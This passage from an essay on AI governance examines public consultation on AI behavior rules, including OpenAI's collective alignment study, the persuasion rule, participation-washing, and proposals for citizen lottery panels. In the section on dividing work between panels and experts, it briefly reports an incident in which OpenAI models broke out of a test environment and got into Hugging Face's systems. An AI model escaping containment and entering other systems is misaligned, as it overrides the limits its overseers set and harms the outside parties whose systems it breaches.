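OpenAI then had a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. OpenAI reports that people agreed with this ranking about 80 percent of the time. This is weaker evidence of public support for the rules than it sounds. If the figure counts pairs of answers, two random rankings would agree half the time. OpenAI also acknowledges that the model had already been trained on human preference data, which probably influenced how it read the Model Spec. It might therefore have agreed with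 people partly because of that training.

The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The persuasion rule falls under political content.

### What happened to the persuasion rule

OpenAI's researchers turned the disagreements into proposed changes, some written by a person and others by a model, and put the proposals through the company's internal review. They did not ask the participants whether the proposals matched what the participants had meant.

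LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) summarizes the results. OpenAI accepted a clarification that models may write political content on any topic for an unspecified or broad audience. It postponed a change that would have allowed erotica for consenting adults, saying this needed more research and product work. It refused to allow more tailored political content, despite substantial support among participants, because it risked large-scale, individualized political targeting. LLMBase is a secondary source, but OpenAI also mentions "scaled targeted political persuasion" as a possibility the study may not have taken into account.

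The persuasion rule was one that participants wanted to loosen but OpenAI kept. OpenAI's change on political content clarified what the Model Spec already intended, whereas loosening the persuasion rule would have changed a principle. OpenAI had said that public input was less likely to change rules at higher levels of authority, and the persuasion rule is at the highest. The rule stayed in the October 2025 version, and the broader commitment against manipulation was still in the October 2026 version.

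OpenAI had a good reason to reject the participants' preference. Participants judged one request at a time, and a single letter to John looks much less dangerous than a million such letters. They were also ranking answers to the person who asked for help, which made it easy to sympathize with someone like the volunteer and forget about John. A lottery panel could have heard from people in John's position, looked at evidence on mass persuasion, and then decided whether to keep the rule. OpenAI left those considerations out of the study and then relied on them to override the participants. It may have reached the right answer, but a critic could fairly ask whether this was participation-washing.

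In January 2026 OpenAI published more of what the participants had told it. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) released about 15,000 criteria for judging answers to 986 requests, including requests based on the persuasion rule. OpenAI had prepared some of the criteria and participants wrote the rest. Participants could not see what others had written, so they could not respond to one another's reasons.

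Hitzig and colleagues also made a shorter list for each request, with up to four criteria that were popular and compatible. As in Anthropic's exercise, this removed much of the disagreement. For example, one invented user, a manager, asks how to avoid hiring women without getting sued. The full list calls for both a clear moral objection and a neutral, non-judgmental tone, but the short list contains neither.

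In a follow-up with 982 people, individuals preferred the answer that scored higher on the participants' criteria a little over 60 percent of the time. The scores matched the group's combined ranking about 75 percent of the time. Even a good summary of what a group wants is therefore a fairly poor guide to what any one member wants, which is a problem for rules that users can't override. The researchers describe the criteria as the participants' views, not OpenAI's, so publishing them did not commit the company to anything.

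In March 2026 OpenAI described collective alignment as a way to help keep humanity in control of how AI behavior is shaped, but its own staff approved the final text of the Model Spec. In August Landemore was still urging the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta to open their rules to a global consultation, and she told Anthropic's chief executive that "the will to use it" was missing. None of the exercises obliged a company to adopt a result. They also did not oblige a company to give public reasons for each refusal, whereas the law requires East Belgium's parliament to do so. OpenAI did give a reason for keeping the persuasion rule, but it did not have to.

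## When public input only covers a decision already made

Participation-washing means using public input to make a decision look publicly authorized when the input could not have changed it. OpenAI learned from about a thousand people that many wanted its models to write more tailored political content, and it kept the persuasion rule anyway. That refusal alone doesn't show participation-washing, because a company that was ready to change its rule but heard no good reason to do so can fairly say that it asked the public. A company that collects comments, ignores them and never mentions them again has wasted people's time, but it isn't participation-washing either, because it hasn't claimed that the public authorized its decision.

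The definition does not depend on motive. Staff may sincerely want to hear from the public, but if their managers have already decided, the people they consult are still misled.

### Advice, market research and failed promises

A company that wants honest advice on the persuasion rule tells a panel that the company may reject its advice, reads the panel's report with an open mind, and then accepts or rejects the advice. Afterward, the company may say that it consulted the panel, but if it rejected the advice, it may not suggest that the panel approved of the result.

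Companies do market research to learn what people like so they can sell it to them. *Power to the People?* (2022) describes how large American corporations brought users into the design of office technology in the 1970s and 1980s to improve quality and save time and money. The products got better, but the users were very unlikely to gain any power from it. Such research is not dishonest, but the same kind of survey becomes participation-washing if a lobbyist later shows it to a senator as proof that the public approved a rule the company would have kept regardless.

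Sometimes an organization means to share power and fails. The French president promised more than he could deliver with his "without filter" pledge to the country's climate convention, though the pledge did give the convention real influence, since some of its proposals became policy. Breaking such a promise is a different wrong from participation-washing, and perhaps a worse one for members who relied on it. Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, recalls that Facebook also once put some of its policies to a vote of its users, which failed because of low turnout. If a company promised to obey such a vote only when half of its users took part, knowing that they never would, the vote would be participation-washing from the start.

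### From Arnstein's ladder to machine learning

The complaint is much older than AI. Sherry Arnstein (1969), in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, ranked ways of involving citizens in public programs by how much power they gave people who had little. From the bottom, her eight rungs are:

- **Nonparticipation:** manipulation and therapy.
- **Tokenism:** informing, consultation and placation.
- **Citizen power:** partnership, delegated power and citizen control.

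Manipulation is the rung of Arnstein's ladder closest to what people now call participation-washing. *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, in extracts published by Connection Newspapers, describes officials who put people on rubber-stamp committees to "educate" them or engineer their support. Consultation through surveys, neighborhood meetings and hearings can be a legitimate step, but Arnstein calls it "still a sham" when it is the only form of participation, because nobody has to take the answers into account. Placation lets people advise while the powerful keep the right to decide, and most lottery panels would be on that rung.

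Arnstein argues that participation without a transfer of power lets the powerful claim "that all sides were considered" while only some sides benefit. She illustrates this with a French student poster that conjugates the verb "participate" but ends with "They profit."

Her ladder ranks participation by power and takes little account of honesty, so a panel that knows it is only advising could be on the same rung as one that wrongly believes it is deciding. A higher rung also doesn't always give everyone else more reason to accept the result. Arnstein was thinking of poor residents taking control of programs that governed their own neighborhoods, whereas a panel that controlled the persuasion rule would also be deciding for John, the neighbor, and everyone else outside it.

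Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, warned their own field against "participation-washing". They had seen it in international development, where powerful agencies relied on what they call manufactured consent, and in architecture, where consultation often made unjust plans look legitimate. They divide participation into three kinds, which *Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024) compares to Arnstein's ladder:

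- **Work** is the labor of people whose photographs, clicks and corrections train a model, often without pay or their knowledge.
- **Consultation** is a short project in which designers ask for opinions and then leave.
- **Justice** is a long partnership in which the people affected help shape the design.

The company exercises were consultations. The Cornell researchers formed a "panel" by reusing old chatbot ratings, which is closer to work than to consultation. *Power to the People?* holds that nobody can participate without knowing it, and by that standard the people who gave those ratings did not participate in the panel.

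Sloane and colleagues also observed that workshops can become performances once cities require them for planning approval. A law that only required AI developers to consult the public could have the same effect. A duty to answer each recommendation, as in East Belgium, would be harder to satisfy with a performance.

They even suggest that participation as justice may be almost a contradiction in terms inside a company. That seems too strong. A company that signed an enforceable contract to follow a panel's wording would still be pursuing profit, but it would have given up the final say over the wording, which a company running a survey keeps.

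### Questions an outsider can ask

People outside a company can seldom find out what it would have done if the public had answered differently, but they can look for signs in what the company published and when.

1. **Did the company gather the input before it decided?** It may already have a draft, since people find it easier to criticize a text than to start from nothing. The trouble starts if it has already promised that text to a regulator or trained its next model on it.
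2. **Who set the questions?** An outside organizer helps only if it can change the questions and the list of options. A company can hire a respected organizer and still ask only about matters it doesn't mind losing.
3. **Did the company say beforehand what would follow?** "We will adopt the panel's wording unless the board rejects it and publishes its reasons" is a promise people can check. "The results will inform our work" is compatible with anything the company does next.
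4. **Did it explain its refusals?** A useful explanation answers the reasons that participants gave. It also lets them reply.
5. **Could any possible result have changed the outcome?** This is the heart of the definition, and usually the hardest to establish.

The best evidence on the last question, whether the company can be persuaded, is a change it plainly didn't want to make. Accepting proposals it already favored proves little, as with the East Belgian recommendations that matched reforms under way. A company might do badly on the other questions, for instance by forgetting to publish a rule for handling the results, and still be won over by a good argument. It could also ask the public early, hire an independent organizer and explain itself fully, even though it had already privately decided to keep the persuasion rule.

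### Grading how much power changes hands

Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, propose a scale for how much decision-making power an organization has handed to a democratic process. The scale is inspired by the levels engineers use for self-driving cars, where control passes from the driver to the machine. They illustrate it with rules on AI persuasion.

| Level | Who decides the rules on persuasion |
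|---|---|
| L0 | The company alone |
| L1 | The company, after asking the public a question of its choice and interpreting the answer |
| L2 | A public process, whose finished rules take effect unless the company amends or vetoes them by a procedure fixed in advance |
| L3 | A public process, with no veto unless a procedure fixed in advance finds the rules infeasible |
| L4 | As in L3, but set events, such as the planned deployment of a model, start the process automatically |
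| L5 | Public bodies, which also decide when and how to run such processes, under checks and balances |

One company can be at different levels for different decisions. It can also hand over power for a limited time, for instance by agreeing that a panel's rule will bind it for two years.

Ovadya and colleagues intend their scale partly to expose participation-washing. A company can honestly run an L1 exercise, in which the public only advises, but it is participation-washing if the company presents that exercise as public control.

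The level measures only how much power has moved, so Ovadya and colleagues separately assess whether the process deserves that power. They consider whether its members were representative and informed, whether someone could manipulate it, whether the company can legally bind itself, and whether anyone is watching. Meta's Oversight Board, for example, reviews decisions to remove posts. They put its rulings on individual posts at L4 and its broader policy advice at L1, but note that Meta didn't design the board to be democratically representative. They also warn that moving a weak process to a higher level could bind a company to a poor decision.

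East Belgium's parliament must debate its panels' recommendations and justify refusing them, but because the recommendations don't take effect by default, the scale apparently still puts the arrangement at L1, the same level as a survey the company can ignore. The L3 exception for infeasible rules could also let the company avoid its commitment if its own engineers decide what is feasible.

Ovadya and colleagues don't say which decisions belong at which level, but they think the moral case for handing over power is stronger when a decision seriously affects outsiders who can't easily opt out. The persuasion rule fits that description because of John.

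### How the Anthropic and OpenAI exercises do

Applied to Anthropic's 2023 experiment and OpenAI's 2025 study, the questions get mixed answers.

| Question | Anthropic, 2023 | OpenAI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Did the input come first? | Yes for a research model, but Claude already had a constitution | Before the next revision, but more than a year after the first Model Spec |
| Who set the questions? | The organizers wrote 21 opening statements and participants added the rest | OpenAI chose the requests and the answers to rank |
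| Was there a rule for what would follow? | Not for Claude | Only that higher-level rules were less likely to change |
| Did the company explain refusals? | Yes, for statements left out of the public constitution | Yes, for its two main refusals |
| Could a result have changed the outcome? | Yes for the research model, and slightly for Claude | Yes for clarifications, but probably not for the persuasion rule |

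Ovadya and colleagues describe Anthropic's exercise as arguably moving from L0 to L1. They add that the exercise could have reached L2 if Anthropic had decided in advance how it would edit, accept or reject the public's principles, and L3 if it had committed to adopting them. OpenAI's study also looks like L1.

The argument that these exercises are cover for company control starts with how the companies described them. According to Huang and colleagues, participants in 2023 read that their input would produce rules for training an AI chatbot, and that the researchers wanted their AI to behave in line with the public's values. Someone who read that could reasonably expect to influence a product, but Claude gained only one principle. The announcement said that members of the public had "collectively directed" a model's behavior, which is true of a research model but easy to mistake for a claim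 about Claude.

OpenAI accurately reported that people in its study largely agreed with the Model Spec and that it had adopted changes from the disagreements. But the change on political content did little for people who wanted the rule loosened. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a vendor's summary, the old text already allowed "general persuasive political content", so participants who wanted help with individual letters gained nothing from the clarification.

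The study also probably couldn't have led OpenAI to loosen the persuasion rule, whatever people answered, because it left out the danger of mass political targeting. OpenAI wrote that it needed more deliberation and expert input before making more consequential changes. If so, the study could never have justified such a change, however many people asked for it.

The case for reading both exercises as early research is also strong. Huang and colleagues called their efforts "very preliminary" and published a long list of their own judgment calls, including some they thought they may have got wrong. They acknowledged the danger of invoking the public's will to justify a model's principles, and avoided claiming that the participants spoke for the American public. OpenAI released its data and listed "legitimacy concerns" among its study's limitations, because people may find a partly automated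 process hard to interpret. It also reported that participants disagreed with it about tailored political content, which a company looking only for cover would be unlikely to do.

Based on what the companies published, the second reading is more convincing. The input probably could not have changed the persuasion rule, but OpenAI didn't claim that the public had approved that rule. It reported the disagreement and explained why it was not following the public's view. The study would become participation-washing if OpenAI later cited the 80 percent agreement figure to persuade legislators that the public had already endorsed the Model Spec, including the persuasion rule.

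The defense that an exercise is only a first step also gets weaker with time. In February 2025 OpenAI wrote that it wanted to consider much broader public input in the future. Its October 2026 revision left the final decision with its own staff, and Anthropic wrote its 2026 constitution without a public process. A company can reasonably call its first exercise a first step, but if its exercises still go no further years later, people are entitled to conclude that it never meant them to.

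### Who is wronged, and how

Participation-washing creates false consent. If OpenAI told the campaign volunteer that a thousand people like her had helped shape the rule that blocked her letter, she might stop objecting out of respect for a public decision, even though the public had decided nothing. The company would also wrong the participants, some of whom may have argued for her side, by using their names and time to support a claim they never made.

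Public input on a decision already made can also weaken the pressure for a law. A legislator who hears that the public has already had its say may turn to something else, and campaigners may spend their limited time on the company's consultation. Huang and colleagues raise a version of this worry about their own work, writing that it could do harm by distracting from public input into how AI companies are governed. Ovadya and colleagues, who support these processes, tell companies that sharing some decisions would cost substantially less than reacting to regulation or being broken up under antitrust law. They also say that government action is crucial, so they aren't offering participation as a replacement for it, though a company could easily take it as one. It is hard to establish how often this delays legislation, since legislators have many other reasons for doing nothing about AI.

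The main reply is that limited input still makes the rules better. When Huang and colleagues asked their two models whether the moon landing was faked, the model with the public's principles explained at length why it was real, while the one with Anthropic's refused to answer. At OpenAI, a researcher reading participants' comments inferred that they would want a model to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference that an automated analysis had missed. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) treats the public model's equal or better performance as a step toward more participatory ways of training AI, but cautions that most participants' preferences would govern everybody. That caution is a little too strong for the 2023 exercise, whose scoring required support in both opinion groups. Despite her scorn, Arnstein also thought consultation could lead to something better.

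These are good reasons to keep asking people, and a company that waited until it was ready to give up control might never ask. But they are reasons to think the rules will be better, not grounds for saying that the public chose them. The company can get the benefits of asking without making that claim if it says plainly that it asked a thousand people, made some of the changes they wanted, refused others and made the decision itself.

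### When the authorities ignore a panel

The Irish experiment by Germann and colleagues gives some evidence, for governments rather than companies, on whether ignoring public advice loses more trust than never asking for it. Every respondent read about a decision she opposed, so if an assembly's advice had been ignored, that assembly had agreed with her. Respondents in that position had an obvious grievance, but on average they didn't rate the process much worse than people who read about a decision made without an assembly. The experiment suggests that a government that ignores an assembly loses the trust it could have gained, and gives less support to the idea that doing so leaves the government less trusted than if it had never asked.

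Those respondents read about an imaginary decision and had put no time into it. Real panel members can react more strongly. Members of the French climate convention gave the government low marks, and members of East Belgium's citizens' council resigned. Meeting the council more often seems to have helped in East Belgium, so a company that rejects a panel's version of the persuasion rule would probably do better to explain why to the members in person than to publish a paragraph months later.

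People can react to a refusal only if they know about it. The Irish respondents knew what the assembly had recommended because the researchers told them, but most chatbot users would never learn what a company's panel had recommended. A company could announce the consultation, stay quiet about its refusals, and keep much of the trust that consulting people brings. OpenAI disclosed its refusal on tailored political content and exposed itself to criticism that a less open company would have escaped. Public trust is therefore a poor safeguard against participation-washing unless someone other than the company publishes the panel's recommendations.

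## Proposals to give lottery panels power over AI behavior rules

AI companies kept the final decision in every consultation they ran. In 2026 two scholars proposed processes that would take some of that power away from them, but neither has been carried out. Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI and law at the University of Texas, would let a panel decide which models the US government may buy. Hélène Landemore would have people around the world agree on a text with moral weight but no legal force.

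### A council that chooses constitutions

Frazier described his People's AI Constitution Council in June 2026. It would work like this:

1. A lottery selects 100 people who represent the country, for terms of two years.
2. Before the term begins, they spend three months learning about AI and the constitutions developers use to train it. Experts in government and industry prepare the material. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would probably do much of the vetting.
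3. AI labs, research nonprofits and university programs submit constitutions. Members of the public can submit one if they gather 100,000 electronic signatures.
4. CAISI checks the submissions for missing parts and undue risks.
5. The members choose three constitutions. They don't draft any.
6. Federal contracts require a model to follow one of the three. A lab may refuse and give up the contracts.
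7. The choices stand for two years, and the next Council can keep, amend or replace them. If new capabilities make a constitution inadequate, CAISI can call the members back sooner and suggest amendments.

Frazier wants a new body because he thinks a large share of Americans would reject anything Congress decided on the subject. In *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance* (2026), he writes that polls aren't enough either, because they give only broad indicators of how the public may judge a proposal.

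Amateurs are better suited to choosing between sets of rules than to drafting them. Panel members could compare two finished texts, ask how models trained on each had behaved, and vote, which is closer to a jury's work than writing a Model Spec from nothing. But the labs would have an advantage, because OpenAI could submit its rules with years of evidence from models trained on them, while a university would have no evidence from a leading model unless a lab agreed to train one on its text.

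The Council's power would come from federal purchasing. Frazier expects few labs to turn down such lucrative contracts, though Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon suggests that a leading lab may sometimes accept losing federal business. Frazier also thinks large firms and nonprofits will prefer models that meet the same standard. That preference would give the government influence over models that everyone uses, but a council chosen by lot would have a better claim to that influence than the officials who wrote the 2026 purchasing terms. Labs could also still sell models trained to other standards.

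### The persuasion rule before the Council

The Council would vote on whole constitutions, never on the persuasion rule by itself. Suppose ten constitutions reach it, five with the rule and five without, and members choose three mainly for other reasons. There is a 1 in 12 chance that all three contain the rule and a 1 in 12 chance that none does. Otherwise, the approved list includes both kinds, and each lab decides whether to adopt the rule when it picks a constitution. The Council would settle the rule only if its members cared enough to insist on it in all three.

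Federal purchasing is also an odd way to enforce this rule. The Hatch Act already bars most federal employees from campaigning on duty, so agencies have little use for letters that turn John against the mayor. The campaign volunteer uses the public version of the model, which the Council's choice would affect only if the developer found it cheaper to train one version for everyone or if other customers demanded the same rule.

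Timing is another problem, because at OpenAI's recent pace the Model Spec would go through seven or eight revisions in two years. If researchers found in the fifth month that tailored letters sway far more votes than anyone had thought, the panel members would have to wait for CAISI to call them back. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, whose secretary answers to the president, and the president's party has a stake in what campaigns may do with AI.

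### Landemore's three tiers

Landemore's August 2026 plan covers the whole world. She would prefer assemblies that meet in person but thinks there may not be time, so the plan begins with whatever is fastest.

1. Within months, AI companies use their chatbots to ask people what they want AI to do for them, what it should never do and who should govern it. Models turn the answers into a minimal statement that most people could endorse, with results by region so that real disagreements stay visible.
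2. People deliberate with one another online in real time, with AI facilitators, and test, correct or replace the first draft.
3. Over several years, citizens' assemblies meet locally and nationally in every country, with referendums where possible. A global assembly receives their results and can ratify, amend or replace the earlier texts.

Only the assemblies clearly depend on a lottery. The first tier is a very large open call. ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users in June 2026, and Gemini and Meta AI have about as many, though many people use more than one. Most of the world's roughly six billion adults would have no way to answer, and those who did would be self-selected. Landemore accepts that this gives the first text only limited legitimacy, but replies that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and that later generations built on and corrected those texts.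 The comparison is only partly fair, because those constitutions had amendment procedures and courts, while correcting a chatbot consultation would depend on somebody paying for the next tier.

In *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, an essay series from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, Liz Barry and Joseph Gubbels criticize AI simulations that stand in for citizens' voices. Landemore's plan avoids this problem because real people answer, but the problem would arise if a company used a model to predict the answers of people in countries where it has few users.

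She wants the United Nations to convene the final assembly and guarantee that companies don't end up owning the process they started. The UN has begun to set up some institutions for AI. Finlay (2026), in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, describes a scientific panel of 40 researchers, which all 193 member states set up, and a Global Dialogue on AI that first met in Geneva in July 2026. Ordinary citizens have a smaller role. Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, report that organizers launched a permanent Global Citizens' Assembly in New York in 2024, with support from Brazil, Ireland and Vanuatu. Its first subject was climate, and its organizers planned to begin on AI in early 2026. In September, Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign to put such deliberation at the center of international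 AI governance, was still designing a toolkit for community assemblies.

### Moral force without legal force

Landemore compares the finished text to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments and campaigners cite. She expects states that refuse to take part to lose diplomatic credibility, access to joint safety research, and favorable supplies of chips and computing power. She acknowledges that many countries that signed the declaration violate it daily.

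The comparison also shows that this kind of force can take decades to develop. The UN adopted the declaration in 1948, and the two treaties that turned most of it into binding law took effect in 1976, while AI behavior rules change every few months. Governments also approved the declaration themselves, so a state that ignored it was ignoring its own promise. The United States would have made no such promise about a text that began as a survey of chatbot users, and American companies design many of the chips that other countries might threaten to withhold.

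Another objection is that an assembly could be influential enough to entrench an early mistake. *World citizen assembly about AI announcement*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a hypothetical world climate assembly in the early 1970s. The assembly might have concluded that air pollution was urgent and that climate change could wait, and later governments could have used that conclusion to justify delay. Landemore's later tiers are supposed to prevent this by replacing the first text before it becomes entrenched. A fixed expiry date, like the one on Frazier's constitutions, would be a stronger protection because it doesn't depend on anyone finding the money or the will to reopen the question.

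### The persuasion rule in three tiers

The first tier would probably produce a sentence such as "AI must not manipulate people," which wouldn't settle whether the volunteer may have her letter. The regional results would be more useful, since they might show that people in one country mind tailored political messages much more than people in another do.

Online deliberation would work better if organizers showed participants real letters. A canvasser and someone who had received a cruel letter could argue about which letters are acceptable, though neither would represent an electorate.

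National assemblies could work out the specifics of the rule. They could draw members from the voters whom the letters target, and a referendum could follow. If countries set different limits, the global assembly could endorse a general principle and leave the details to them. OpenAI would then have to decide whether to follow the French rule for French voters, and the plan would not require it to. The company's own text would stay in force until the assemblies finished, and if that took a few years, the period might include two national elections.

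### An assembly on the pace of AI, not its values

A month later, Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, proposed an assembly on how fast companies should make AI more capable. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026) calls for a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of labs and national governments. The assembly would not decide what models value or refuse, so it would not change the persuasion rule. The proposal is still relevant because it aims to hold rivals to a common rule by building trust, whereas Frazier would use money.

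Landemore and Tang compare the AI race to a stag hunt. Hunters who stay together will catch a stag, but if one leaves to chase a hare, the others go hungry. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two labs each gain 4 if both slow down and 2 if both race. If only one slows down, it gets nothing and the other gets 3. A lab that thinks its rival will slow down with probability *p* expects 4*p* from slowing down and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) from racing. Slowing down is better only if *p* is above two-thirds, so confidence that the other lab will slow down matters more than an order to do so.

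Independent evaluators inside the labs could supply part of that confidence. But Landemore and Tang argue that evaluators can't reassure a rival if the labs engage them and define the risk thresholds they use. Landemore and Tang also want a witness that every side finds credible, and an assembly that no lab or government controls might be one.

The argument depends on the payoffs. If racing alone were worth 5 instead of 3, a lab would do better by racing no matter what it believed about its rival, so a witness would make no difference. Governments may well see the race that way. According to Eunews' *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026), President Trump dismissed the industry's warnings that month as exaggerated, and China's foreign ministry warned against fearmongering. Either government could ignore the assembly, which would then reassure nobody.

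### Dividing the work between panels and experts

A more modest design would give panels only the tasks that suit them. Applied to the persuasion rule, it might look like this:

| Task | Example | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Set values | Weigh a citizen's freedom to persuade against the recipient's interests | Panel |
| Diagnose an incident | Find out why a model began writing letters it should refuse | Technical experts |
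| Respond to an emergency | Suspend political writing just before an election | Officials or the company, within limits a panel set earlier |
| Review conduct | Judge whether they kept to those limits | Panel |

Panels are bad at diagnosing AI incidents. Eunews mentions one in which OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A panel of a hundred people meeting on weekends couldn't have traced the cause in time to help, and a detailed public briefing might have taught somebody to repeat the breach. But the panel could have decided in advance when a company must shut a system down and whom it must tell.

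The last task resembles the work of Bagg's oversight juries, except that an earlier panel, not a legislature, would have written the standard the reviewers apply. The reviewers would still learn about the incident from the experts who diagnosed it, so at least some of those experts should not work for the company.

The division also has the same weakness as Rose's split between values and implementation, because whoever writes the persuasion rule's examples decides what the rule forbids. The panel should therefore vote on the examples too, even if engineers draft the first version.

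### Authorization, accountability, capture and contestation

| Design | Who could authorize it | Who answers for the result | Easiest route to capture | How outsiders can contest it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frazier's Council | Congress by statute, or a president by order | The officials who keep it running | CAISI's control over briefing, vetting and early review | A petition for a rival constitution, then a new Council |
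| Landemore's three tiers | Companies at first, then governments and the UN | Nobody clearly | The companies' questions and summaries | Later tiers and national referendums |
| Assembly on pace | Governments, if they agreed to heed it | Governments and labs that follow it | Pressure from the states that are racing | Public argument and pressure on governments |
| Values and review panels | The legislature or company that creates them | Whoever acts within the panel's limits | The experts who report what happened | A complaint that triggers a review, if the rules allow one |

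Frazier's Council depends on the institutions it is meant to improve on. A president could probably start it by executive order, as Trump did with ideological neutrality, but the next president could end it as easily. A statute would last longer, but Congress would have to pass it, and Congress's low standing was the reason for the Council. Landemore has a harder problem because she argues in her book that a majority vote should authorize government by lot, and no such vote is possible worldwide. She partly avoids the problem by proposing a text that nobody has to obey, which needs much weaker authorization than a rule that decides who gets federal contracts.

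Blame is harder to assign when more parties share a process. If the volunteer disliked a rule from the three-tier plan, OpenAI could say the world had asked for it, while the UN could say that companies ran the consultation. Under Frazier's plan, she could at least vote against the politicians who kept the Council. The labs would also have to explain their choices, since each would have picked its constitution from a list of three.

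That list makes capture easier, though, because a company only needs the Council to include its constitution, not to judge it the best, and can then carry on as before. CAISI's several roles add to the worry, since it would help train the members, vet the options and decide when to reopen the question. Rose cites a survey in which Americans trusted independent experts more than the federal government or industry to set guardrails for AI, but Frazier would draw the experts who write the training material from government and industry. Letting members call their own witnesses, and letting petitioners as well as CAISI demand an early review, would help with both problems.

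None of the designs gives the volunteer a way to raise her own complaint and get an answer, which Lafont's objection seems to require. A petition with 100,000 signatures is a tool for organizations, and the parties and campaign firms are among those most likely to use it. A panel could instead set aside a day each year to hear objections from people whose requests a model refused and from people who received what it wrote, then publish a reply to each type of complaint. This would be cheap and wouldn't require giving anyone a veto.

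### What a company could do by itself

A company could start by committing in its charter to adopt a panel's wording, subject to a veto by its directors, which would be L2 on the scale of Ovadya and colleagues. Shareholders can amend charters, so an enforceable contract with an outside body would be harder to undo. A company could also change who runs it. Around the Davos meeting of 2024, Landemore put forward an idea she shared with the philosopher John Tasioulas, that a worldwide citizens' assembly might replace or join the appointed members of OpenAI's board. Directors chosen that way would also have a say over matters such as finance and hiring, where a panel has less to offer, so a panel with power over the behavior rules alone would be easier to defend.

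The company should also give up control over organizing the panel. Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) includes the option of a funded expert body that commissions public deliberation on AI, sometimes from existing assemblies. A developer could pay into such a body and let it write the question, choose the witnesses and publish the report.

*Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, a self-published essay, proposes parallel lottery juries to oversee advanced AI, with a further jury to settle conflicts and an open ledger of hearings. Two panels would be better than one, partly for statistical reasons. A rule backed by 45 percent of the informed public would win a simple majority on both of two independent 100-member panels less than 2 percent of the time. A rule with 55 percent support would win on both about two-thirds of the time, far more often than it would get 60 votes on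 a single panel. Giving each panel its own organizers and witnesses would also stop one slanted briefing from deciding the matter.

A company can't bind its competitors to a panel's decisions, so OpenAI could follow a panel faithfully and still lose political customers to a developer that wrote tailored letters for anyone. A company also can't protect panel members' jobs while they serve, compel people to attend, or give anyone the authority to decide what voters may receive from strangers.

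### What needs a law

Binding every developer would require a law, as would forcing companies to hand over records. In the United States, a law that made developers adopt a panel's rules on political messages would probably face a First Amendment challenge. That may be a good reason to prefer conditions on government purchases, although courts also limit the conditions governments can attach to contracts. The executive branch can change many purchasing terms without Congress, but only a statute would keep a council in place when the presidency changes hands.

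A legislature could also leave the final decision with each company but require it to respond to the panel, as East Belgium's parliament must respond to its panels. Every large developer would have to publish, within a fixed time, whether it accepts each recommendation and why. A legal deadline would go further than the European Commission has with its own lottery panels. The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy* reports that about 150 people from all 27 member states gave the Commission 23 recommendations after discussions that included AI, and that the Commission said the recommendations would inform its work.

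Under the persuasion rule, OpenAI could still refuse the volunteer her letter after a panel had said she should have it. But it would have to give its reasons by a deadline it hadn't set, and so would every competitor. The panel should stay in place long enough to read those reasons.
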